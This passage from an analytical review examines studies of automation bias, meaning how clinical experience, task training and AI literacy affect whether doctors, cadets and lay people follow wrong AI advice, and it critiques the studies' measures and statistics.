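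Each group had only two radiologists, with 30 altered cases apiece, so the difference in the AI-first condition was 25 biased decisions against 18. Differences in the individual radiologists' habits could alone explain that gap. Reading order made less difference than one might expect, with 36.1 per cent of decisions biased overall when the AI came first and 33.9 per cent when it came second.

### The same eardrums with and without advice

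Hedman and colleagues collected the figures that the mammography experiment lacks. Their participants classified 21 photographs as showing a normal eardrum, an acute infection or fluid behind the eardrum. They then saw the photographs again in a new order, with probabilities that supposedly came from an AI system. One of the researchers had made these up, giving the highest probability to the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and to a wrong one for three. The table gives the percentage of right answers without and with this advice.

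| Clinical experience | People | 18 images with right advice | 3 images with wrong advice | All 21 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 73 | 69 → 83 | 35 → 17 | 64 → 74 |
| Up to 5 years | 78 | 64 → 81 | 40 → 24 | 61 → 73 |
| 6–10 years | 74 | 67 → 83 | 42 → 27 | 64 → 75 |
| 11 years or more | 34 | 71 → 87 | 56 → 36 | 69 → 80 |

With the AI, students were 66 points more accurate on the images where its advice was right than on those where it was wrong. For the most experienced physicians, the gap was 51 points. This resembles the mammography result, but here the unaided answers show where the gap came from. Before seeing any advice, students were already 34 points less accurate on the three images the AI got wrong, because those images were harder. Right advice then raised their accuracy by 14 points, and wrong advice lowered it by 18. For the most experienced physicians, the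 initial gap was 15 points, right advice raised accuracy by 16, and wrong advice lowered it by 20.

Wrong advice thus lowered the senior physicians' accuracy slightly more than the students'. The physicians were still more accurate because they were better at the hard images to begin with. The same may or may not be true of the radiologists who read the mammograms, but a larger gap among juniors is not enough to show that juniors rely on the AI more.

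Hedman and colleagues nevertheless write that the most experienced physicians were "not misled by incorrect AI suggestions". They appear to base this on a ratio they call automation bias, which is the number of correct first answers that participants abandoned after wrong AI advice divided by the number they kept. The ratio was 1.2 across all participants (174 abandoned, 148 kept), 1.4 for the students and 0.9 for the most experienced group. At 0.9, the most experienced physicians still abandoned about 47 of every 100 correct answers when the AI contradicted them.

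The ratios suggest that the most experienced physicians used the advice better than the students did. Converted to Schemmer and colleagues' measures, the results give a relative self-reliance of about 42 per cent for the students and 53 per cent for the physicians, and a relative AI reliance of about 48 and 60 per cent respectively. The physicians more often kept their right answers and more often accepted useful corrections, so they were better at choosing when to follow the AI.

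That advantage is uncertain because it is based on three photographs and, in the most experienced group, on about 57 right first answers that were followed by wrong advice. Participants also changed some answers for reasons unrelated to the AI. In 284 of the 3,132 cases where the first answer and the advice were both right, the participant's final answer was wrong.

The clearest case for a protective effect of experience comes from a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 scans for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, with and without AI. On the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable without AI, but only 23 per cent with it. The share fell from 60 to 47 per cent among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent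 among very experienced readers.

The three groups judged these scans about equally well on their own, so a difference in unaided skill can't easily explain why only the less experienced changed their ratings. But each percentage covers just 30 readings, and the result concerns only false alarms.

### Specialists, certificates and a month on the ward

*Investigating physician trust in AI systems* summarizes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave chest X-rays with diagnostic advice to radiologists and to physicians in internal and emergency medicine. The researchers attributed the advice either to an AI system or to a radiologist, and some of it was wrong. Both groups were susceptible to wrong advice regardless of its stated source, but the non-radiologists were more susceptible. The physicians' decisions also varied considerably within each specialty.

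Wrong advice was persuasive under either label, so the difference between the specialties probably reflects how they respond to advice in general. A physician who rarely reads chest X-rays has less experience to draw on when judging any second opinion, including a colleague's.

Training in a narrower task also appears to help. According to Leroy and colleagues' summary of a wound diagnosis study by Kücking and colleagues with 210 participants, certified training and physician-level experience reduced agreement with wrong AI recommendations but did not eliminate automation bias.

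*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compared early-stage radiology residents with advanced residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation. Misleading AI output nearly halved the early-stage residents' accuracy on malignant cases. The advanced residents chose the right next step in 88 per cent of malignant cases when the AI was right and 96 per cent when it was misleading, a difference that could be due to chance.

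The early residents struggled partly because they lacked skill. Even with accurate AI output, they gave the right BI-RADS grade in only 44 per cent of malignant cases. The difference between the early and advanced residents cannot be attributed to the rotation alone, because the advanced residents had also spent longer in radiology. Comparing residents in the same year before and after the rotation could separate its effect from that of time in radiology.

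The autism experiment found the largest difference between trainees and qualified clinicians, but also the least reliable one. Its AI system highlights behaviours in a child's record that match the diagnostic criteria and suggests whether the child has autism. When the system was wrong, none of the trainees' four decisions was right, compared with four of the qualified clinicians' six (67 per cent). Six of these ten decisions concerned the same child, whose record still contained, by mistake, a sentence stating the diagnosis.

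When the AI was right, the trainees made 11 right decisions out of 16 and the qualified clinicians made 9. Leroy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that experienced clinicians may trust their own judgment too much. A difference of two decisions is too small to support that, although doctors who resist all advice, right or wrong, would produce the same pattern.

### Why experience did not predict benefit

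In the largest study of the question, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), experience barely predicted how much radiologists benefited from AI. The study analysed 140 radiologists' readings of chest X-rays from 324 patients. For each of 15 findings, the radiologist gave a probability from 0 to 100. The study defined error as the distance between that probability and a reference value, and the benefit of AI as the radiologist's error without it minus the error with it.

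The benefit varied between radiologists, from 1.4 points of improvement to 1.3 points of harm. Unaided errors averaged between about 6 and 14 points, so the variation was large enough to matter. If someone could sort them perfectly by benefit, the upper half of radiologists would gain 0.47 points and the lower half would lose 0.36.

Yu and colleagues tried to predict which radiologists would benefit more from AI, based on whether they had more than six years of experience, specialised in chest imaging and had used AI tools before. The half predicted to benefit more gained 0.07 points, while the half predicted to benefit less gained 0.09. None of the three factors predicted the benefit on its own either.

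Measured skill was no better at predicting who benefits from AI once Yu and colleagues had corrected for regression to the mean. Suppose a radiologist does poorly on her unaided cases by bad luck alone. Her luck will probably be closer to normal on the cases she reads with AI, so the AI will appear to have helped her. For the same reason, it will appear to have hurt a colleague who was lucky on his unaided cases. An analysis that uses the same cases to measure both skill and benefit will therefore make weak radiologists appear to gain most, even when the AI helps everyone equally.

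To avoid this, Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' skill on one set of cases and their benefit from AI on another. When they deliberately used the same cases for both, each extra point of unaided error seemed to add 0.36 points of benefit. With separate cases, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. Radiologists who did better alone generally also did better with AI.

Experience mattered for mammograms and aneurysms but not here partly because the studies measured different outcomes. Dratsch and colleagues measured accuracy on cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong, whereas Yu and colleagues averaged over all cases. In the eardrum data, experience made a large difference after wrong advice, when accuracy ranged from 17 per cent among the students to 36 per cent among the most experienced. But it made little difference to the overall gain from AI, which was between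 10 and 12 points in every group.

The frequency of AI errors also matters. In the mammography experiment, 30 per cent of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. In Yu and colleagues' data, the AI missed the reference value by more than 80 points in only 371 judgments, compared with more than 176,000 in which it was within 20 points. These gross errors increased the radiologists' own error by 16.8 points on average. Spread over all the judgments, that comes to less than 0.04 points, so a radiologist who was unaffected by such errors would barely have stood out in the averages.

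The null result is also about benefit rather than reliance. Two radiologists can benefit equally even if one follows the AI often and the other rarely, as long as the first gains more from right advice and loses more from wrong advice. Yu and colleagues' finding rules out seniority as a way to choose who should get this kind of AI assistance, but it does not show whether senior radiologists follow wrong advice less often.

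Doctors of every grade respond to AI advice when it is right. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) showed 20 chest X-rays to 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments. Half of the doctors were general practitioners, and the rest were residents or specialists in emergency medicine. Half of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around the lung. The doctors first judged each image on their own, then saw the AI's output and said whether they would order a CT scan.

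Doctors initially missed a subtle pneumothorax in 339 cases. After the AI's alert, they ordered a scan in 211 of these cases and kept their wrong answer in the other 128, which is under-reliance. The alerts significantly increased scan orders among general practitioners, residents and specialists, and at every level of seniority. The AI was right on all 20 X-rays, so the experiment didn't test who would follow a false alarm.

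### Explanations for lay people and for doctors

An AI system's reasons for its advice might help people judge when to follow it, but evaluating those reasons takes some knowledge of the task. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested four forms of advice on people with and without medical training. One group saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heatmap of the image regions that influenced the prediction, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V.

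In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training decided whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of the 12, and its help raised their average accuracy from 69.7 to 75.8 per cent.

| Form of advice | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
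| With heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With prose explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The prose made lay people follow the AI more, whether the AI was right or wrong. Even a low-quality explanation persuaded them if it was fluent. Compared with the prediction alone, the prose raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. On these figures, the prose improves overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58 per cent of the time. This AI was right 83 per cent of the time, so the people who read the prose improved the most, by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for those who saw only the prediction. However, the groups' final accuracy did not differ reliably.

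For a system this accurate, the explanation that produced the most over-reliance also produced the largest average gain. But most of the improvement with AI came from recognising harmless moles, which matters less than catching melanomas.

In the second experiment, 153 primary-care doctors named the disease in 12 photographs and could give up to three answers. The AI was right in about 79 per cent of cases. When it was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them.

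However, the doctors' first answer was right only 11.5 per cent of the time without AI, so their accuracy could not fall much. If the cases on which the AI erred were no harder than the others, a doctor who copied every wrong suggestion would have lost less than 12 percentage points. The lay people also had only two options, so anyone who rejected a wrong "melanoma" was left with the right answer, while a doctor who rejected a wrong diagnosis still had to find the right one among dozens of skin diseases.

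The doctors may even have relied on the AI too little. With its help, their first answer was right 33 per cent of the time, and one of their three answers was right 60 per cent of the time. They would have scored about 79 per cent by putting the AI's diagnosis first in every case.

Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, so the two groups can be compared on the same task. They classed a participant as "deferential" if the participant was wrong on every case the AI got wrong, and found more deferential participants among the students than among the doctors. But this label doesn't separate deference from lack of skill. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5 per cent of the time would still be classed as deferential about three times in four, because each participant saw only two or three wrong predictions.

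The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice. Among the lay people, for example, the deferential participants had an unaided accuracy of 65.8 per cent, compared with 72.5 per cent for the others. Anyone who was already wrong on both of the images that the AI got wrong, and stayed wrong, counts as deferential even though the AI did not change their answers. The comparison is therefore weak support for the lead author's remark in Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that the people who could gain most from AI are often the most likely to be misled, though the remark may be true.

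The four forms of advice ranked differently among the doctors. The prediction alone raised the accuracy of their first answer most, by 25.8 points, and the prose explanation raised it least, by 17.7 points, though this difference could be due to chance. Xu suggests that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the explanation against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. But these doctors' unaided diagnoses were usually wrong, so this account fits them less well than it fits doctors who know the disease in front of them.

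Heatmaps had a much larger effect on the breast radiologists in Pesapane and colleagues' experiment. When the radiologists saw an altered recommendation first, adding a heatmap cut the share of biased decisions from 36.1 to 17.8 per cent. The least experienced pair improved most, from 41.7 to 20.0 per cent, but even the most experienced still went wrong in about one altered case in six. For lay people judging moles, a heatmap did not reduce the harm from wrong predictions. A radiologist knows what a tumour looks like and can tell when the highlighted area doesn't match the recommendation, which a lay person usually can't.

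The radiologists' improvement has two other possible explanations. They did the readings with heatmaps last, when they were seeing the same 200 mammograms for the third time. The researchers had also altered the AI's recommendations by hand, and if the heatmaps still reflected the original recommendations, a mismatch between a heatmap and the altered recommendation could have revealed the change. With a genuine AI error, the heatmap and the recommendation would come from the same mistake.

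### Findings the AI leaves unmarked

Most of the experiments above gave an explicit suggestion for every case, so their evidence that experience helps mainly concerns commission errors. They provide little evidence about omission errors, such as overlooking a lump that the AI left unmarked.

A study by Taib and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, covers cancers that the AI missed as well as false alarms. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The tool itself made the errors, missing the cancer on 14 of the mammograms and marking harmless areas on another 14.

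On the mammograms with missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71 per cent alone and 39 per cent with the AI. Eye-tracking cameras showed that their gaze paused slightly less often on these images with the AI, 0.44 times per second compared with 0.47 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the readers had significant experience with mammograms but limited exposure to AI.

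False alarms had the opposite effect. On the normal mammograms that the tool had marked, the readers correctly found no cancer 21 per cent of the time alone and 39 per cent with the AI. The tool's scores may explain this improvement, rather than an ability of experienced readers to see through false alarms. The tool marked every area that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. On one normal mammogram, it displayed two marks with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on that image when reading alone, but only two did so with the AI. Taib and colleagues count such marks as false positives, but a reader could reasonably take a low score as reassurance.

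The residents who had completed a breast rotation resisted misleading AI output on malignant cases, but they had a stated risk estimate to disagree with. Knowing what a tumour looks like helps a reader reject a claim about a lump she is looking at. If an unmarked image leads her to search less, she can't apply that knowledge to a lump she hasn't noticed.

Yu and colleagues' results point the other way. Radiologists' errors grew when the AI overestimated the probability of a finding, while most underestimates were associated with smaller errors. The AI displayed a number for each of the 15 findings, so radiologists could at least consider every one. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring from this pattern how the AI influenced people, because the AI's errors were related to how likely the finding was in the first place.

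So experience does not prevent omission errors. Whether it reduces them is unknown, because Taib and colleagues' results don't compare readers at different levels of experience. In an editorial on the study, quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser suggests that experience could even hurt, because readers used to an AI that performs well might overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

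### What a clinician's record can predict

In these studies, senior clinicians usually give more right answers than juniors when the AI is wrong, but they still make many errors that they would not have made alone. Part of their advantage comes from being better at difficult cases. The aneurysm study and the bias scores for mammograms suggest that senior readers are also less swayed by false alarms, but the two results come from only 36 readers in total.

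Training in the specific task is somewhat more consistently linked to resisting wrong advice. Radiologists resisted wrong advice on chest X-rays better than other physicians did, people trained in wound care agreed with wrong recommendations less often, and residents who had done a breast rotation withstood misleading risk estimates. None of these comparisons held general seniority constant, so the differences may be due to years of experience rather than the training.

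Measured skill ought to be the best predictor of the three, since a person needs it to recognise a wrong suggestion, but researchers have tested it least. Yu and colleagues tested it properly, but as a predictor of benefit from AI rather than of reliance. The skin-disease experiments compared deferential participants with others, but defined deference partly by lack of skill. A sound test would measure each clinician's accuracy on one set of cases, then count separately how often she follows right and wrong advice on another set.

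Until such tests exist, a hospital can't tell from a doctor's title or years of experience how she will use a given AI system. Yu and colleagues recommend measuring each radiologist's response to the system on cases that resemble the hospital's own patients before deciding who should work with it. Some of those cases should be ones where the AI fails to mark a real finding, because experienced readers lost the most on such cases.

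## Knowledge of AI and training in its use

AI knowledge is what a person knows, from study or use, about how AI systems work and fail. It is different from task expertise. A radiologist who reads mammograms well may know nothing about how her software works, and the engineer who could build that software may be unable to find a tumour.

People with task expertise can recognize wrong advice by looking at the case, while people who know about the AI know how often to expect wrong advice and, at best, on which cases. To know that she should keep her own answer on the eight blurred scans, the novice in the earlier example needed to learn that this particular system did badly on blurred images. She could learn that only from someone who had tested it, and a lesson that AI makes mistakes would not have been enough.

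Many proposals nevertheless rely on general training about AI. Ibrahim and colleagues write that teaching people how AI systems work, and what they can and cannot do, can help them decide when to rely on AI. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the declaration calls for training personnel in the capabilities and limits of these systems to reduce the risk of automation bias.

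### Friend or foe, in nine countries

The best-known evidence on AI knowledge and reliance comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an online experiment with 9,016 adults, about 1,000 from each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples represented each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented urban adults.

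Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They first did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each whether they were right. Ten real rounds followed, five easier and five harder. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and part of the aircraft was hidden. After the first answer, an adviser gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change the answer.

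Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied three things about the adviser: whether it was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained, and whether its advice was right or wrong. This made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

After the ten rounds, participants answered questions that Horowitz and Kahn combined into an index of AI background from 0 to 1. Familiarity, such as following news about AI or having studied it, made up two-fifths of the index. Experience made up another two-fifths and covered programming, use of products such as translation apps, and awareness that those products use AI. Knowledge made up the last fifth and was measured with two quiz questions, one of which asked for the types of machine learning. Only 25 people got both questions fully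 right.

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people's AI background grew. They based this on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge. They expected people with no AI background to be wary of AI, those with a little to trust it too much, and those with a lot to know when to question it. The table gives the predicted probability that participants changed their first answer after receiving the AI's advice. The estimates include a separate baseline for each country, so differences between countries do not produce the pattern.

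| Measure | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with the least AI background are slightly averse to algorithms, while people with a little more knowledge show automation bias, which levels off among those with the most knowledge.

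### Why a switch rate cannot show bias here

The table counts every change of answer, whether it corrected a mistake or caused one. The experiment randomized whether the advice was right or wrong, so both happened often. As a hypothetical example, two participants each get 100 rounds of AI advice, half of it wrong.

| | Participant A | Participant B |
|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 60 | 60 |
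| Changes from wrong to right | 15 | 5 |
| Changes from right to wrong | 5 | 15 |
| Switch rate | 20% | 20% |
| Final answers right | 70 | 50 |

Both would sit at the same height on Horowitz and Kahn's curve, though the AI helped one and harmed the other.

A related problem is that the labels on the curve don't match the switch rates. Horowitz and Kahn call people at the bottom of the index, who switched 20 per cent of the time, relatively averse to AI, but they call people at the top, who switched 16 per cent of the time, appropriately reliant. If a low switch rate is a sign of aversion, the people with the most AI background were the most averse.

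There is also no obvious right amount of switching to compare these figures with. On a question with two possible answers, advice that is right half the time carries no information, so anyone better than chance at the task would get fewer answers right by always following it. But participants did not know that the advice was random, and many had just read that the adviser had been extensively tested, which is a good reason to defer to it. They also averaged only 2.65 right answers in five practice rounds, or 53 per cent, so following random advice would have lowered their accuracy by almost nothing on average.

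One of Horowitz and Kahn's supplementary results separates good switches from bad ones. Among participants who scored below 60 per cent in practice, about half the relevant switches were corrections when AI background was low, and nearly 70 per cent were when it was high. Guessing first and then switching blindly would give 50 per cent, so the higher figure suggests that people with more AI background chose better when to follow the AI. This is the experiment's best evidence that AI knowledge helps, although it does not appear in the headline curve.

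### The peak at middling knowledge

The claim that reliance peaks at middling AI knowledge is weaker than the table makes it look, even as a statement about switching. Horowitz and Kahn fitted an equation for the log-odds of switching that includes the terms 1.289 × index − 1.547 × index². The curve peaks at an index of 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so most were on the part of the curve where more AI background goes with more switching.

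The fall to 16 per cent is an extrapolation beyond the observed scores. The equation gives 20 per cent at an index of 0 and 16 per cent at an index of 1, but the highest score in the summary statistics is 0.86, where it gives about 19 per cent. The simple averages, calculated without the equation, peak much earlier, around the mean score of 0.22, and decline past 0.31. The data therefore show some sign of a decline, but the two methods place its start at different scores, and too few people scored high enough to establish how far it goes.

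The index also measures familiarity with AI more than understanding of it. None of its questions covers when an AI system is likely to be wrong, the part of AI knowledge that should matter most for judging advice. An older online experiment, *Misplaced Trust* (2020), included people with five levels of expertise in mathematics, logic and machine learning, and found that people at every level trusted machine-learning recommendations when they should not have.

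### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Cadets there learn about AI as part of their education. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets scored 0.41 on a reweighted version of the AI background index, and the comparison group scored 0.25.

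Kahn and colleagues counted errors only in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. The public rejected correct advice in 45.1 per cent of trials and the cadets in 44.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues infer that the cadets were less prone to automation bias but just as prone to algorithm aversion.

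The denominators of these percentages seem to include trials in which the error could not occur. Four of the nine conditions supplied AI advice, so five easy rounds for 702 people should yield about 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 trials with AI advice. The published total is 1,592. For the cadets, the same calculation gives 524, and the published total is 516. Both totals therefore seem to include all trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. The table recalculates the rates assuming that half the advice was wrong, as the design intended.

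| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| As a share of trials with wrong advice | 18% | 8% |
| As a share of right first answers that met wrong advice (estimate) | 35% | 10% |
| Did not switch to right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| As a share of trials with right advice | 90% | 89% |

The third row agrees with Kahn and colleagues' own regression, which covers only trials with wrong advice and predicts 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets. The fourth row also accounts for how often each group's first answer was right, because wrong advice can mislead only people who started with the right answer, and the cadets did so more often. If both groups were as accurate in the easy rounds as in practice (52 per cent for the public, 77 per cent for the cadets), the public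 gave up about a third of the right answers that the AI contradicted, and the cadets about a tenth. The gap between the groups on wrong advice is real, and probably wider than the headline figures suggest.

The finding on right advice fails the same check. If 229 of about 258 trials with right advice were true rejections, the cadets' first answer was wrong in at least 89 per cent of those trials, although they had got 77 per cent right in practice. The count must include people who were right from the start. A cadet who called an aircraft friendly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer seems to count as having rejected the advice. The figures therefore also cannot support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that both groups were more inclined to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice.

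By a rough estimate, the public switched to right advice in about 78 of the some 380 trials in which their first answer was probably wrong (20 per cent), and the cadets did so in about 29 of 59 (49 per cent). These numbers would change a good deal if the advice did not split exactly in half, but they give no reason to think that the cadets ignored useful corrections as often as the public did.

### Whether AI training explains the difference

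The cadets made fewer errors, but their knowledge of AI may not be why. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues respond that the aircraft task does not depend on technical knowledge and that most people still know little about AI. They accept that some of the cadets' higher AI scores come from wider exposure to AI tools since 2022.

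A bigger problem is that the public scored only 52 per cent in the practice rounds, about what guessing would produce on a question with two possible answers, even though they had no time limit and got feedback after every round. The cadets scored 77 per cent, which means that most of them could do the task. The comparison is therefore partly between people who had good reason to trust their own answers and people who did not, either because they found the task hard or because they did not try. The cadets' course director had invited them to take part and offered a small bonus towards their grade.

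After Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, the cadets still followed wrong advice less often. The scores themselves did not predict this error. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, and the adjustment removes only the part of a difference in skill that the scores capture.

The same regression is awkward for the idea that AI knowledge protected the cadets. With membership of the academy accounted for, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. Its coefficient was 0.069, with a standard error of 0.116, so it was indistinguishable from zero and leaned, if anything, towards more errors. A defender could reply that a straight-line term would miss an effect that rises and then falls. But on the equation from the nine-country experiment, an index of 0.41 is almost exactly at the peak, so the average cadet should have been among the people most ready to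 switch. (The reweighting makes the two indexes only roughly comparable.)

Cadets also differ from the public in ways unrelated to AI. Of the cadets, 72 per cent were men, compared with 43 per cent of the public, more of them studied science or engineering, and all had military training. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in training, while the public switched about equally often for both (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference to the cadets, which suggests that the difference between the groups was not specific to AI. Officers may learn to consider how well tested any source is, or the cadets may only have read the instructions more carefully.

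Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused the difference. Proving it would require comparing cadets who had received the AI teaching with cadets who had not.

### Doctors who took a course on chatbots

A group at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) ran three trials in Pakistan with doctors who had all received training in AI. In the first, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors worked through up to six written cases with the usual reference sources, and one group also had GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training, which LUMS reports included how to recognise the AI's mistakes. Doctors with GPT-4o scored 71.4 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6 per cent for those without it.

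The chatbot alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could consult it, so on average these trained doctors would have done better by relying on it more. They still beat it in 31 per cent of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the research, attributes this to warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the AI missed.

The second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, looked at what happens when the chatbot is wrong. Its 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. In the summer of 2025, they diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to open ChatGPT's recommendation for each one. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. The errors were subtle, but MedPath's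 registry entry for the trial, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes them as ones a trained doctor should be able to identify.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% CI −19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% CI −26.6 to −10.0) |

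These averages include the three cases with sound advice, so they understate the drop on the others. If both groups did equally well on the sound cases, doctors given flawed advice scored about 62 per cent on the flawed ones (2 × 73.3 − 84.9), about 23 points below the comparison group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger still for those who read the advice.

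These doctors still made errors after training, but the trial cannot show whether training helped, because every doctor had taken the course. It also cannot show how much harm the wrong advice did, because the comparison group had AI too, with the right diagnosis available on screen for the three flawed cases. A doctor who ignored ChatGPT altogether would have scored lower than that group on those cases without showing any automation bias. The 23-point difference therefore combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of right advice.

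The first trial suggests how the two might divide. In that trial, trained doctors without AI scored 42.6 per cent, well below the 62 per cent estimated for doctors given flawed advice. The cases and scoring may have differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, these results do not show that doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have done with no advice. A third group without AI would have allowed a direct comparison.

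### What a course changes and what it leaves alone

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested whether teaching pupils in their last year of high school about ChatGPT reduces their over-reliance on it. A randomly chosen group read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly, and the others did not. All the pupils then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

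The pupils adopted 52.1 per cent of the wrong recommendations, and reading the text did not significantly reduce this share. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the study, pupils who had read the text also ignored more of the correct recommendations. A warning that ChatGPT can be wrong applies equally to every recommendation, so it gave pupils who could not solve the puzzle a reason to doubt the AI but no way to tell which recommendations to doubt. A 20-hour course for doctors might do better than one short text for teenagers, but the Pakistani trials cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant took it.

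Other training has made people more favourable towards AI. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* tested general practitioners and internists in several countries before and after a course on using AI. After the course, they scored higher on test cases with AI, considered it more accurate and felt more confident using it in practice. Those who finished were probably keener on AI than most doctors. The study did not test how they would respond to wrong advice, and a doctor who thinks more highly of AI after a course could become easier to mislead.

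Measures of attitude can also make a course look more effective than it is. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model in training, and 133 people in a control group did not. The players rated their AI literacy higher afterwards (55.2 points, compared with 51.4). Their trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70, but the control group's fell almost as much, from 4.91 to 4.54, so the drop is little evidence that the training made people more sceptical. The researchers suggest that trust fell in both groups because both activities discussed the limits of AI. The experiment studied whether AI could persuade people, and its results on literacy and trust don't show whether anyone became better at handling advice.

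The same lesson can have opposite effects on different people. The tutorial in *Knowing About Knowing* did not change reliance overall, but it improved appropriate reliance among people who had overrated their own performance and worsened it among those who had underrated theirs.

On this evidence, teaching people about AI changes what they say they know and makes them more or less willing to follow its advice, depending on the lesson. It has not yet been shown to help them judge which advice to follow, apart from a suggestive result among low scorers in the aircraft task. That judgement depends on recognising an error in the case at hand, which a general course does little to help people do.

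*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the third Pakistani trial, which gave doctors information about the individual case. All 72 doctors had training in AI and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with errors planted in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets and a traffic light for each recommendation.

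According to the trial's entry on the registry site ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average sets the light's colour. The light is red when the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange when it is higher but below 100 per cent, and green when all three models report full confidence.

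Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each. Both groups had training, so the difference comes from the cues. The trial did not test the cues separately, but the light seems the more likely cause. ChatGPT's score on standard test sets is a poor guide to cases where half the recommendations contain planted errors, and Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that ordinary users can make sense of such scores at all.

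Qazi and colleagues call the cues a behavioural nudge, meaning a change in presentation that steers people's choices without restricting them. But the light also gives the doctor a second opinion on the case, and its value depends on whether the other models detect the error. They may do so easily when a researcher has planted it in an otherwise sound recommendation. If ChatGPT makes an error of its own on a hard case, the other models may make the same one with the same confidence, and the doctor would see an orange or green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

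## Thinking style, confidence and disposition to trust

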